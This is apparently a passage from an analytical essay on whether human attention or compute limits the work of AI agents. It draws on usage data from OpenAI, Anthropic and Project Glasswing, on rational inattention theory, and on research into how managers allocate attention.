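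The test was meant to load the system, so the to-do app it produced didn't need to be good. Still, it had plenty of compute, used almost no human attention, and produced little of use. It lacked the tests, documentation and structure that the OpenAI team had spent months building for its own product. People can't store attention, but they can store some of what it produces, and Symphony's teams were drawing on a large stock of that earlier work.

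### How many agents people run

Few people outside OpenAI come close to the five-session ceiling. Johnston and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, analyzed Codex use in the week before June 11, 2026. They counted agents as running at once if their work in separate threads overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

| Codex users | Never ran two agents at once |
|---|---|
| On individual accounts | 63.9% |
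| On organizational accounts | 67.4% |
| OpenAI employees | 10.7% |

Most users outside OpenAI who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. At OpenAI, 28.6 percent of users ran five or more at some point in the week.

The OpenAI employees help separate compute from attention because their compute is effectively free to them. The median employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on June 11, and compute can't have stopped that employee from using agents more. The limit may have been attention, or the employee may have had no more work that seemed worth handing over. The threshold for the top 1 percent was about 71 agent-hours a day, equivalent to three agents running day and night. That figure had grown by nearly 88 percent since early April.

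The limit for everyone else is harder to identify. Someone who never runs two agents at once might be short of attention, have a subscription with a usage cap, or not have worked out what to do with a second agent. Johnston and colleagues lean toward explanations of this last kind. They argue that if only the model's capability mattered, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. They take the large differences in use as a sign that access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and review processes matter too.

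Their adoption figures support this. Fewer than 1 percent of active users on individual accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3 percent on organizational accounts. The others used only ChatGPT. People who haven't started delegating work to agents aren't short of compute or of the attention to supervise agents, so most people weren't yet limited by either input.

Peak numbers also overstate how many agents people supervise at once. In Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, which uses a software vendor's data, even users with high peaks spent more than 80 percent of their active time on a single agent. Users who had peaked at four or more agents ran that many only 3.9 percent of the time. Jellyfish Research attributes this to an "attention barrier," meaning that a person can prompt only one agent at a time, so opening more windows mostly leaves more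 agents waiting. This fits what the OpenAI engineers reported, but the numbers would look much the same if people rarely had four suitable tasks at once.

In 2025, the agents themselves were a bigger part of the problem. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work to Claude. They used it constantly, but worked alongside it and checked its work, particularly when the stakes were high. Even so, merged pull requests per engineer per day had risen by 67 percent when Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

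The attention needed for each piece of work was already falling. Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. But employees also reported using Claude in 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year before. Halving the interventions each piece of work needs doesn't reduce the total demand on people's attention when they also delegate twice as much work.

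### Anthropic's waiting agents

A year later, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same company, concluded that the acceleration of agents' work makes human attention "the bottleneck for agent output." By August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Among researchers the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

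They report that agents spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. Taken literally, this means agents could do up to five times as much work in the same time if people always answered at once. A few very long waits can produce a figure like this, though. Suppose an agent works in ten stretches of ten minutes each. Its user answers within a minute nine times, then goes to bed and replies six and a half hours later. The agent has waited for 80 percent of the session, though the user was slow only once. In SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of agent sessions, most waits for human input are short but a few are extremely long, which suggests that this pattern is common.

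An idle agent also uses very little compute, because the chips that run it can serve somebody else while it waits. So 80 percent waiting doesn't mean that 80 percent of the compute is wasted. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If people somehow answered five times faster, Anthropic would need up to five times as much compute for these sessions, and compute might well become the limit.

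Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports that a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. These totals are weak evidence of a shortage, because much of an agent's output is intermediate work that no one has any reason to read.

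How employees responded to the problem is more convincing. Some built an agent that triages requests from other agents. Others set agents to review each other's output, or wrote detailed specifications for groups of agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to such "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 percent, and reached 29 percent in the infrastructure group. People don't usually go to this much trouble to save something they have plenty of. These employees used compute, and some attention up front, to reduce later demands on their attention.

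Triage seemed worthwhile because, as one engineer complained, the agents were like children who ask for help with equal urgency whether they need a juice box opened or have cut a finger and are bleeding. Another employee described the situation in the words that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) uses as a title, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

The study also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't, following the same people over time. Adopters produced considerably more code, and agents' code was no more likely than handwritten code to be deleted or reverted. This is decent evidence that agents raise output, although engineers chose when to adopt them. It doesn't show which input limited output afterward.

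Anthropic is also an unusual employer. It tripled in size within a year, it sells Claude, and one employee spoke of an "eternal pressure" to move quickly and use Claude for everything. Staff under that pressure may start more agents than they can use well. They would really be short of attention, but they could relieve some of the shortage by starting fewer agents.

### Project Glasswing

Most of the people short of time in Anthropic's security project had not started any agents themselves. The company launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, which is often maintained by a few volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws,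 but now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them.

The May figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* show where the work piled up:

| Stage, as of May 22, 2026 | Open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the model found | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 |
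| Reported to maintainers, with or without that review | 1,596 |
| Patched | 97 |

Reviewers had checked about 8 percent of the candidate flaws, and about nine in ten of those were real. Another hour of review would therefore have confirmed more flaws, while more scanning would have added to the candidates still waiting for review.

But confirming a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Maintainers had patched only 6 percent of the flaws reported to them, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Adding reviewers might mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queue. So although reviewers' time limited how many flaws were confirmed, maintainers' time was probably the scarcer input for making software safer.

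In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates, about 6,000 of them manually reviewed. Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. If the counts are comparable, the number of reviewed flaws had roughly tripled since May while the number of candidates had grown by about a quarter, so review was catching up. Patching was not keeping up. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings by November but only 217 as fixed. It had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

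This looks like the reverse of Symphony, because Anthropic added compute without adding much maintainer time, and the output that matters barely changed. But some of the autumn's findings were too recent for anyone to have fixed, and the record has other gaps. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. KIberblick also thinks that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details.

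VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, suggests that the number of fixes is low because many of the reports may not deserve one. The ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Maintainers who ignore such reports might be using their time well.

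Even a bad report takes time to reject, though, and Anthropic doesn't supply that time. A director who starts too many agents has to deal with their output, but here one company ran the model and other people had to read the reports. The maintainers were in the position of Simon's Foreign Minister after the new printers arrived. Anthropic's new scanning service is opt-in, so projects can decide whether they want the reports, but VulnCheck complains that it also shifts validation from Anthropic to the maintainers. That would shrink Anthropic's backlog without reducing the total attention the findings require.

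### Compute for users and compute for laboratories

Demand for compute grew very fast in at least some places in 2026. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first half of the year. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

Better models may add to the demand for compute. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's employees start tackling harder problems as soon as a new model is available. Harder problems probably need longer runs, so a director's compute bill can rise even if the price of a given task falls.

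But rising demand causes a shortage only if chip supply fails to keep up. One fast-growing product and one unusual company also can't represent the whole market.

An individual user who is short of compute would hit a usage cap or run out of budget. Someone who reaches a weekly cap on Wednesday, with tasks written and time to review the results, is short of compute for the rest of the week. Johnston and colleagues list cheap, unrestricted use among the reasons OpenAI is an unusually favorable setting, which suggests that many people elsewhere face limits. Their usage figures don't separate users who hit a cap from those who stopped because they were finished or tired, so it is unclear how many people are limited by compute.

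Companies' budgets, however, are weak evidence that developers' attention has been scarcer than tokens. Montes de Oca put typical spending on tokens at 1 to 2 percent of what a developer costs. A company that found its developers idle for lack of tokens could double that budget for the price of a small raise. Many companies haven't, perhaps because their developers couldn't use the extra tokens or because whoever controls the budget doesn't see what they would be worth.

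AI laboratories are in a different position because they need compute for more than running agents. OpenAI's engineers can use as much as they like, but OpenAI could use the same chips to serve customers or train its next model. An agent-hour can therefore have a shadow price of zero for the engineer but a high one for the company. We can infer from the absence of a limit that managers think their staff's use is worth its cost, but not that the company as a whole has enough chips.

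Suppose agents can write ten training experiments overnight, each of which needs 1,000 chips for a week, and the research team has 2,000 chips. The team can run two experiments a week. If a researcher needs two hours to plan and judge each one, both take only four hours of attention. Running a third would require another 1,000 chips, and an extra researcher wouldn't help. Better agents make the chip shortage worse because they produce more experiments worth running, which also makes it more important to pick the right two.

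Compute is probably the scarcer input for much of the work at leading laboratories, but the evidence is thin. Wilmers and colleagues measured how long agents waited for people. Showing that compute is scarcer in research, and by how much, would require a comparable record of how long experiments wait for chips.

### Which input bound whom

Attention was the scarcer input for people who already ran several agents with ample compute. The case is strongest for OpenAI's engineers, because the evidence shows what happened both when they added sessions and when each task needed less of their attention. It is weakest for the laboratories' own experiments, where the argument that compute was scarcer rests mostly on how such research works.

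| Who | Binding input | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI engineers supervising Codex sessions | Attention | Productivity fell beyond five sessions; merged changes rose after Symphony | Fairly firm on direction, weak on size |
| The median OpenAI employee | Something other than compute | Unrestricted use, yet only 2.5 agent-hours a day | Firm that compute wasn't the limit, weak that attention was |
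| Anthropic employees | Attention | Staff built tools to triage agents' requests | Moderate; the 80 percent waiting figure adds little |
| Open-source maintainers receiving Glasswing reports | Maintainers' time | Thousands of new findings, few new fixes | Moderate; some findings were recent or not worth fixing |
| Most other users | Probably neither | Few had adopted agents, and most who had ran one at a time | Weak; some may have hit usage caps |
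| Laboratories running training experiments | Probably compute | Experiments, customers and staff compete for the same chips | Weak; mostly inference |

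## Where attention should go, according to rational inattention theory

A director with limited attention has to choose what to check. Rational inattention is a theory of how to choose well, by weighing the value of information against the attention it requires. It comes from the macroeconomist Christopher Sims, who wanted to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news that anyone can look up. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a person as a communication channel of finite capacity, like a telephone line, which limits how much of what they observe can affect their actions. The theory concerns where attention should go, even if urgent or noisy messages pull it elsewhere.

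### Measuring attention in bits

Sims measured uncertainty with entropy, a quantity that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, entropy is

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

Entropy is measured in bits. The flip of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Four equally likely outcomes have two bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one occurred. A coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time has only 0.08 bits, because the outcome is nearly certain.

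Attention reduces entropy, and the amount of attention is the entropy before looking minus the average entropy afterward. Information theorists call this difference mutual information and write it as I(y; x), where x is the true state of affairs and y is the action the person takes. The action can stand in for what the person learned, because learning a distinction that doesn't change the action would be wasteful.

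In the standard version of the theory, which Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review, a person chooses how y will depend on x in order to maximize

E[U(y, x)] − λ × I(y; x)

U(y, x) is the payoff from action y when the true state is x, E is the average over everything that could happen, and λ is the amount subtracted from the payoff for each bit of attention used. In words, people want their actions to fit the facts, but only as closely as is worth the effort. The beliefs they might hold after looking must also average out to what they believed before.

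In Sims's theory, people choose the form of their information as well as the amount. They can ask about anything, in as much detail as they like, whereas in most earlier models they could only take one fixed piece of information or go without it.

Instead of putting a price on attention, Sims originally assumed that a person had a fixed number of bits and used them as well as they could. For any single decision, the two versions give the same answer, because a capacity limit gives attention a shadow price.

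The number of bits a person needs doesn't determine how many minutes it takes to get them. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that mutual information is proportional to the number of signals a person needs if the information comes in the best possible form. A director may get one bit in seconds by asking whether an agent's total matches the invoice, but may need an hour to work out the same answer from the agent's code.

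### Two agents and one director

Suppose one agent forecasts next month's coat sales and another forecasts glove sales. The director can check and correct both forecasts before ordering stock. Measured in thousands of units, the forecast errors have a variance of 4 for coats and 1 for gloves, so typical errors are about 2,000 coats and 1,000 gloves. The errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, and the loss from each error is its square.

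For a bell curve, each bit of attention cuts the variance to a quarter. If the director gives b1 bits to coats and b2 bits to gloves, the expected loss is

4 × 2^(−2 × b1) + 1 × 2^(−2 × b2)

and b1 + b2 can't exceed the director's capacity.

| Bits available | Bits for coats | Bits for gloves | Variance left, coats | Variance left, gloves | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
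| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1** |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

With one bit, the director should use all of it on coats and ignore gloves. Attention removes a fraction of the remaining variance, so it removes the most where the most remains. The first bit lowers the variance of coats to 1, the same as gloves. Any further attention should be split equally, so with two bits, coats get 1.5 and gloves get 0.5, which leaves each with a variance of 0.5.

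Stakes affect the division of attention in the same way as variance. If an error in the glove forecast costs twice as much as an equal error in the coat forecast, the director should treat the glove forecast as if its variance were 2. One bit then splits into 0.75 for coats and 0.25 for gloves. If glove errors cost four times as much, each forecast gets half a bit, and if they cost sixteen times as much, gloves get the whole bit.

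It can therefore be optimal to ignore some agents entirely. The director uses the glove forecast without checking it, knowing that it contains errors, because looking for them would leave larger errors in the coat forecast. In this example, giving every agent a quick glance leaves a loss of 2.5 instead of 2, though it may feel more responsible.

If attention has a price per bit instead of a limit, the director should work on a forecast until its variance falls to about 0.72 times that price, and should give no attention to a forecast that starts below that level. A price of 1.39 gives the same result as the one-bit limit, and a price of 0.69 gives the same result as the two-bit limit.

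The two versions differ when circumstances change. Suppose the coat agent gets worse and its variance rises from 4 to 16. A director limited to two bits should now use both on coats, so the variance left in gloves doubles from 0.5 to 1 although the glove agent's work hasn't changed. A director who pays 0.69 a bit would use one more bit on coats and keep checking gloves the same amount. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a similar explanation for financial contagion, in which investors with limited capacity turn to a market in distress and neglect a healthy one.

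The best thing to check also depends on what the director needs to know. If the coats and gloves share a warehouse and only their combined volume matters, the director can check the total, perhaps against last year's figure for the whole warehouse. The total has a variance of 5, which one bit cuts to 1.25. Using the same bit to check the forecasts separately would leave a total variance of 2.

Assuming that errors follow a bell curve simplifies the arithmetic, but AI agents' errors may not follow one. An agent that is usually right and occasionally disastrous can have the same variance as one that is always slightly off, though the two need very different checks. In a later paper, *Rational Inattention*, Sims objects that economists often assume bell-shaped uncertainty even where they can't justify it.

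### Accepting or rejecting a result

Directors often accept an agent's work or send it back rather than correct it themselves. Maćkowiak and colleagues analyze a similar choice, in which an employer decides whether to hire an applicant. The employer needs to know only whether the applicant is better than leaving the job open. Finding out how much better would waste attention, since it wouldn't change the decision. The employer should rarely hire terrible applicants or reject excellent ones, but will often be wrong about borderline applicants, where mistakes matter little.

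In one of their illustrations, hiring an applicant is worth either half a unit more or half a unit less than leaving the job open. Once the employer is about 90 percent sure either way, they do best to decide without examining the applicant. Similarly, a director should accept an agent's work unread if it is very likely to be good, but how sure they need to be depends on the stakes and on how scarce their attention is. If a bad result would do far more harm than a good result would do good, 90 percent wouldn't be nearly enough.

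Reputation has a larger effect when attention is limited. An employer who expects more of an applicant also searches less for reasons to reject them, so the applicant benefits twice. Similarly, an AI agent with a slightly better record could get much more of its bad work accepted.

### Focusing on a few tasks

Identical agents should get equal attention in Sims's model. If the coat and glove forecasts both had a variance of 4, giving half a bit to each would leave a total loss of 4, while giving the whole bit to one would leave 5. But *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) found that when tasks depend on each other, an organization may do best by concentrating attention on a few of them, even if all are equally important.

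In Dessein and colleagues' model, each person runs one task and learns something about it that nobody else knows. Acting on this knowledge improves that task but causes problems if the others don't hear about the change and adjust. The model builds on a distinction that Herbert Simon and James March drew in 1958. People can coordinate by plan, doing what they agreed beforehand, or by feedback, telling each other what has changed. Feedback takes attention, which the model measures as time in meetings.

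The share of local news that a person should act on is

φ / (φ + β × (n − 1) × e^(−t))

where φ is the value of adapting to the news, β is the cost of a mismatch with another task, n is the number of tasks, and t is the attention that the task receives. People who get more attention can adapt more, because the others will know about it. The more they adapt, the more important it is to listen to them. People who get no attention stick closely to the plan, and since everyone already knows the plan, there is little to gain from listening to them.

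Suppose an organization has ten identical tasks with φ equal to β. Without attention, each person acts on 10 percent of their news. Dividing three units of attention equally would raise this to 13 percent for everyone, a total gain of about 30 percentage points. Giving all three units to one task would raise its share to 69 percent, a gain of 59 points. The organization should therefore focus on one task, and it doesn't matter which. With six units, it should focus on two.

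When tasks differ in importance, the most important ones get the attention. A task that becomes slightly less important can lose all of its attention if it is no longer among them. Dessein and colleagues also find that an organization should focus on fewer tasks as it grows or as its tasks become more interdependent.

A director with ten agents building parts of one product could apply this by letting one or two of them depart from the design and holding the others to written instructions. OpenAI's engineers divided their work similarly when they left routine tickets to Symphony and worked on one hard problem at a time. But the reasoning doesn't apply to agents doing unrelated jobs. It may also be weaker for agents than for people, because agents can read each other's notes without taking up anyone's time in a meeting, and easier communication makes it worthwhile to let more tasks adapt.

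*Managerial Style and Attention* (Dessein and Santos, 2021) shows that in complex environments, managers allocate attention in ways that amplify small differences in what they know. Two directors with the same agents and slightly different backgrounds might therefore run very different projects. In simpler environments, how managers allocate attention reduces such differences.

### Starting agents and keeping up with them

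The economist Sharon Gifford studied how entrepreneurs divide their attention between starting new ventures and maintaining existing ones. In deciding whether to start a venture, an entrepreneur has to consider what will happen to the others while she is busy with it. A director faces much the same choice between launching new agents and attending to those already running.

Suppose a launch and a check each take ten minutes, and a running agent goes off course unless the director checks it every two hours. Checking twelve agents takes up all of the director's time. A thirteenth is worth starting only if it is more valuable than the agent it would displace, however cheap the compute is. Early in the day, when few agents are running, launching is the better use of time.

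*Managerial Attention and Worker Performance* (Halac and Prat, 2016) treats attention as something that managers build up and can lose. Its example is a chief operating officer who regularly meets the head of a division. Most of the officer's effort goes into learning enough about the division to recognize a good idea, rather than into the meetings themselves. That understanding lasts for a while, then fades as the officer turns to other matters. Similarly, a director who has followed a project closely may be able to judge its results in a few minutes, but would have to relearn much about the project after a month away. This is another reason to stay with a few agents' work instead of rotating through all of it.

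Halac and Prat focus on how a manager's attention affects workers. In their model, an attentive manager sometimes notices good work and rewards it, perhaps only with praise. The worker can't see whether the manager is paying attention, so effort depends on how likely that seems. Recognition proves that the manager is attentive. As time passes without any, the worker increasingly doubts that the manager is paying attention and makes less effort.

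The manager could prevent this by always restoring lost attention, but that can't last. If workers were certain of the manager's attention, they would work hard anyway, so the manager would be tempted to withhold it. Instead, the manager waits, then restores attention only some of the time, and the workers' effort continues to fall. As it falls, there is less good work to notice, which makes a recovery less and less likely.

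If managers mainly notice bad work, as they might in maintenance or quality control, effort levels off once the manager starts investing in attention again, instead of continuing to decline. An AI agent isn't working for praise or a bonus, so these results apply more naturally to employees who review agents' work. A missed error is easier to notice than a careful review that found nothing, so reviewers are probably closer to the quality-control case. However, the model is about workers in general and hasn't been tested on people who review AI.

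### Laboratory tests

Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested whether people adjust their attention as the theory predicts. The working-paper version, Dean and Neligh (2018), gives the design in detail. Students looked at a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose between bets that depended on how many were red. They had no time limit and could count the balls, so they made mistakes mostly because they didn't think counting was worth the effort.

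In an experiment by Dean and Neligh, 52 students had to tell whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and points raised their chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67 percent at the lowest reward to 75 percent at the highest. The choices of 81 percent of the students showed no significant departure from the general theory, but this test is fairly easy to pass, because the theory requires only that people use what they learn sensibly and don't become less accurate as rewards rise.

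In another experiment, 28 students chose between a safe 50 points and a bet that paid slightly more than 50 in one case and clearly less in the other. Counting the balls to find out which case applied was hardly worthwhile, and students took the bet only 28 percent of the time when it was the better choice. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points when the original bet was bad and nothing when it was good. This made counting worthwhile, and students who counted often discovered that the original bet was the best choice. They now took the original bet 56 percent of the time when it was the best choice. If people's attention were fixed, adding an option could not have made them choose the original bet more often.

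The assumption that every bit of information takes the same effort to acquire fits the data much less well. For a reward of 5 points, students were right 67 percent of the time, which is odds of about 2 to 1. Under this assumption, multiplying the reward by 19 should raise those odds to 2^19, or roughly 500,000 to 1, but the actual odds were 3 to 1. Averaging over different people could distort this comparison, but individual results show the same pattern. In 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than predicted 66 times and significantly more only 8 times.

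Entropy also doesn't account for how similar two possibilities look. If attention is measured by entropy, telling 49 red balls from 51 should take no more attention than telling 40 from 60 when the probabilities and rewards are the same. But in a test, 23 students made more mistakes when the number was close to 50. So a subtle flaw in an agent's work probably takes more attention to find than an obvious one, even if both are equally likely and equally harmful.

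People were also reluctant to stop looking. Dean and Neligh varied the probability of each outcome and told 54 students what it was. Someone who guesses right 70 percent of the time after a brief look should stop looking when one outcome has a 75 percent chance, and always bet on that outcome. Only about 30 percent of the students who should have done this did, though they did it more often than students for whom looking still made sense. If directors behave similarly, many will keep checking agents they would do better to ignore.

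In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2026), Caplin, Martin and colleagues tested Sims's original capacity limit with data from this and two other sets of experiments. If capacity is fixed, people doing a single task should be equally accurate whatever the reward. In most of the tasks, including counting balls and finding the most common shape, higher rewards made people more accurate, so capacity wasn't fixed. Rewards had no clear effect when people judged angles, possibly because more effort doesn't help much with that.

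For most tasks, then, a model in which people give more attention when more is at stake fits better than one with a fixed limit. But Dean and Neligh's sessions lasted at most about an hour and a half, and a director may not be able to keep up the extra effort all day.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2018) compares studies of how buyers respond to the less visible parts of a price, such as sales tax. Average attention is 0.44 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and it is higher when people have more to gain from paying attention.

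### What the director has to know already

The experimenters told the students the probabilities. The theory's main weakness as a guide to directing AI is that, to apply it, a director has to know how uncertain and how important each agent's work is before deciding whether to look at it.

Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory doesn't require accurate beliefs, since people can still make the best choice given their beliefs. But they acknowledge that wrong beliefs can do more harm in this theory than in other models, because such beliefs also misdirect attention. They expect the theory to work best for repeated decisions, such as those of a manager who reads hundreds of job applications and has learned which parts matter. It fits new situations less well. Directors make many repeated decisions, but a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task can make what they have learned out of date.

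Suppose the director believes that the glove forecast has a variance of 1 when it is really 16. With one bit of attention, the director uses it all on coats, expecting a loss of 2 but getting 17. A director who knew the true variance would have used the bit on gloves and had a loss of 8. The mistake can also last a long time, because someone who never checks the glove forecast has little chance to discover how bad it is.

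Neyman's rule for dividing human judgments among tasks never ignores a task, and with the original figures it gives coats two checks for every check on gloves. The rule is for estimating something from a sample, so a task that nobody samples yields no estimate. Sims's director can ignore gloves only because they already have a belief about gloves. The director has more reason to check everything at least occasionally when the grounds for that belief are weaker.

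Guarding against wrong beliefs can add little to the director's loss. If half a bit halves a forecast's variance, whatever the variance's true size, splitting one bit equally between coats and gloves leaves a loss of 2.5 instead of 2 when the director's beliefs are right, and 10 instead of 17 when they are wrong. The equal split is better if there is more than about a 1 in 15 chance that the glove forecast is that bad. This calculation leaves out what the director would learn about the glove agent by checking it, which would also help in later months.

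## Where managers' attention goes in practice

Few managers work out how uncertain each forecast is before deciding which one to check. Studies of how people run organizations suggest that their attention mostly follows meetings, reports, deadlines and feelings. Nearly all of this research concerns managers with human staff, but people who direct AI agents probably have many of the same habits.

### One goal at a time

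Simon began this line of research in 1947 with a book on how administrators make decisions. He argued that organizations make up for people's limited attention by giving each person a narrow job and settling many questions higher up. Narrow jobs also limit what people notice. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* cites a 1958 study by Simon and a colleague in which industrial executives noticed the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's goals.

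Richard Cyert and James March, from the same research group, asked what happens when those goals conflict. Suppose a factory manager wants long, steady production runs and a sales manager wants to fill rush orders. No schedule fully satisfies both. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March argued that firms often leave such conflicts unsettled and attend to one goal after the other. A firm might keep production smooth until customers complain, then satisfy customers until the factory is in disorder. This saves attention because nobody has to decide how much a steady schedule is worth compared with a happy customer, but one month's decisions can contradict the next month's.

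A director working alone can do the same thing. Someone who tells agents to work faster before a launch and to test more thoroughly after a bug never says how much speed to give up for reliability. Agents that follow the latest instruction will alternate between favoring speed and favoring reliability.

Cyert and March also wrote that managers start looking for solutions when results fall below a target and stop when results recover. Managers first consider solutions close to what the firm already does. They also look first near the symptom, so when sales fall they start with the sales department, even if the cause is in the factory.

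Under rational inattention, a task deserves attention if it is uncertain and important. Managers who behave as Cyert and March described will instead ignore a task that meets its target, however uncertain the task is. They would ignore an agent whose work passes every test, even if the tests measured the wrong thing.

The evidence for this account is mixed. A study of insurers that Jonaityte and Warglien cite found that firms turned their attention to growing once they had met their profit goals, which fits the idea that firms take goals in turn. Many studies find that firms search more when they miss a target, but some don't. The claim that they search nearby doesn't always hold. Keil, Syrigos and colleagues (2023) found in *(In)Consistent Performance Feedback and the Locus of Search* that pharmaceutical firms became more likely to search far from their existing technology when they fell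 short on a primary goal. How firms search also seems to depend on what they compare themselves with. According to *Different Aspirations, Different Directions*, in the Journal of Management Studies, firms that fall behind their peers search more broadly, while those that fall behind their own past results search more deeply.

Reports help determine which shortfalls managers see. In 1954 Simon and his colleagues studied the accounting departments of seven organizations and found that managers used the same figures both as a scorecard, to learn whether they were doing well or badly, and as a guide to which problems they should look into. To find those problems, managers looked for numbers that were out of line and stepped in there. This uses attention efficiently as long as the important problems show up in the numbers.

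### From issue to decision

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), the organizational scholar William Ocasio built a general theory from such observations. He thought that later researchers had lost Simon's interest in how a firm's structure directs attention. His theory starts from three principles: people act on the few issues they are focusing on, those issues depend on the situation they are in, and the firm's rules, resources and relationships largely determine that situation.

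In this theory, an issue is a problem, opportunity or threat that people have a category for. An answer is a response they know about, such as a routine or a project. Channels such as meetings, reports and budget requests bring particular issues and answers to particular people.

Suppose customers complain that a machine part cracks. More happens around a firm than anyone can notice, so the complaints have an effect only if someone recognizes them as an issue and a channel carries them to people who can act. If they appear in a monthly report as the cost of refunds, the finance committee may see a small expense and raise the refund budget. If they go to the engineers' weekly meeting, with a cracked part on the table, the engineers may redesign it. The decision also affects what happens later, since a redesigned part produces different complaints and a larger refund budget makes the old ones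 easier to ignore.

Ocasio describes how the details of a channel affect what people notice. A committee that meets in a factory is more likely to think about production, and firms often hold meetings off-site to encourage new ideas. The agenda determines which issues come up, and the length of the meeting limits the time each one gets. People outside the room can also influence decisions, as when a chief executive shapes what the board's pay committee decides without belonging to it.

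As evidence for the effect of situations, Ocasio cites experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least in places that were clean except for a single piece of litter. Ocasio's explanation is that the single piece draws attention to the rule against littering. The experiments are good evidence that small features of a situation can change what people attend to and do, but they aren't evidence about companies.

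Ocasio presents no new company data and acknowledges that the mechanisms are general and abstract. The theory can explain both why a firm adapts and why it fails to, which makes it hard to refute. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the more specific studies that followed, which covered US banks from 2002 to 2010. Banks whose top managers had paid focused and consistent attention were more likely to respond to the mortgage crisis by reducing their exposure to real estate loans. Better-run banks might have been more likely both to pay such attention and to reduce their exposure, so the attention may not have caused the reduction.

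Executives don't fully control the channels either. A restructuring at the telecommunications company Ericsson disrupted existing channels, and employees then revived some of them and combined others with new elements.

A director's channels include the list of finished tasks, the notifications and the summary at the top of each agent's report. Ocasio's theory probably applies to these quite directly, because it is about what reaches a person and in what form. A director who reviews work through a list sorted by completion time will tend to think about the most recently finished tasks. Directors can often redesign these channels in an afternoon, while few employees could change their company's budget process that quickly.

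### What chief executives do all week

The best evidence on how managers spend their time comes from diaries. In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Bandiera, Prat and colleagues tracked how 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States spent a week. Researchers phoned each executive or their assistant in the morning to ask what was planned, and again in the evening to ask what had happened. They recorded 42,233 activities, noting what each was, how long it lasted, whether it was planned and who took part.

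The average executive's diary covered 50 hours. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (Sadun 2023), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that the median executive spent more than half of their working time in meetings. The share was just over 40 percent for executives in the bottom quarter and 65 percent for those in the top quarter.

Executives spent only 4 percent of their time on what they called emergencies and canceled just under 10 percent of planned activities. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that the schedules mostly reflected conscious planning. But the survey recorded only activities longer than 15 minutes, so it missed the short interruptions through which many requests reach a busy person. Staff also probably handle most emergencies before the chief executive hears of them. A director who receives agents' questions directly could have a much less orderly week.

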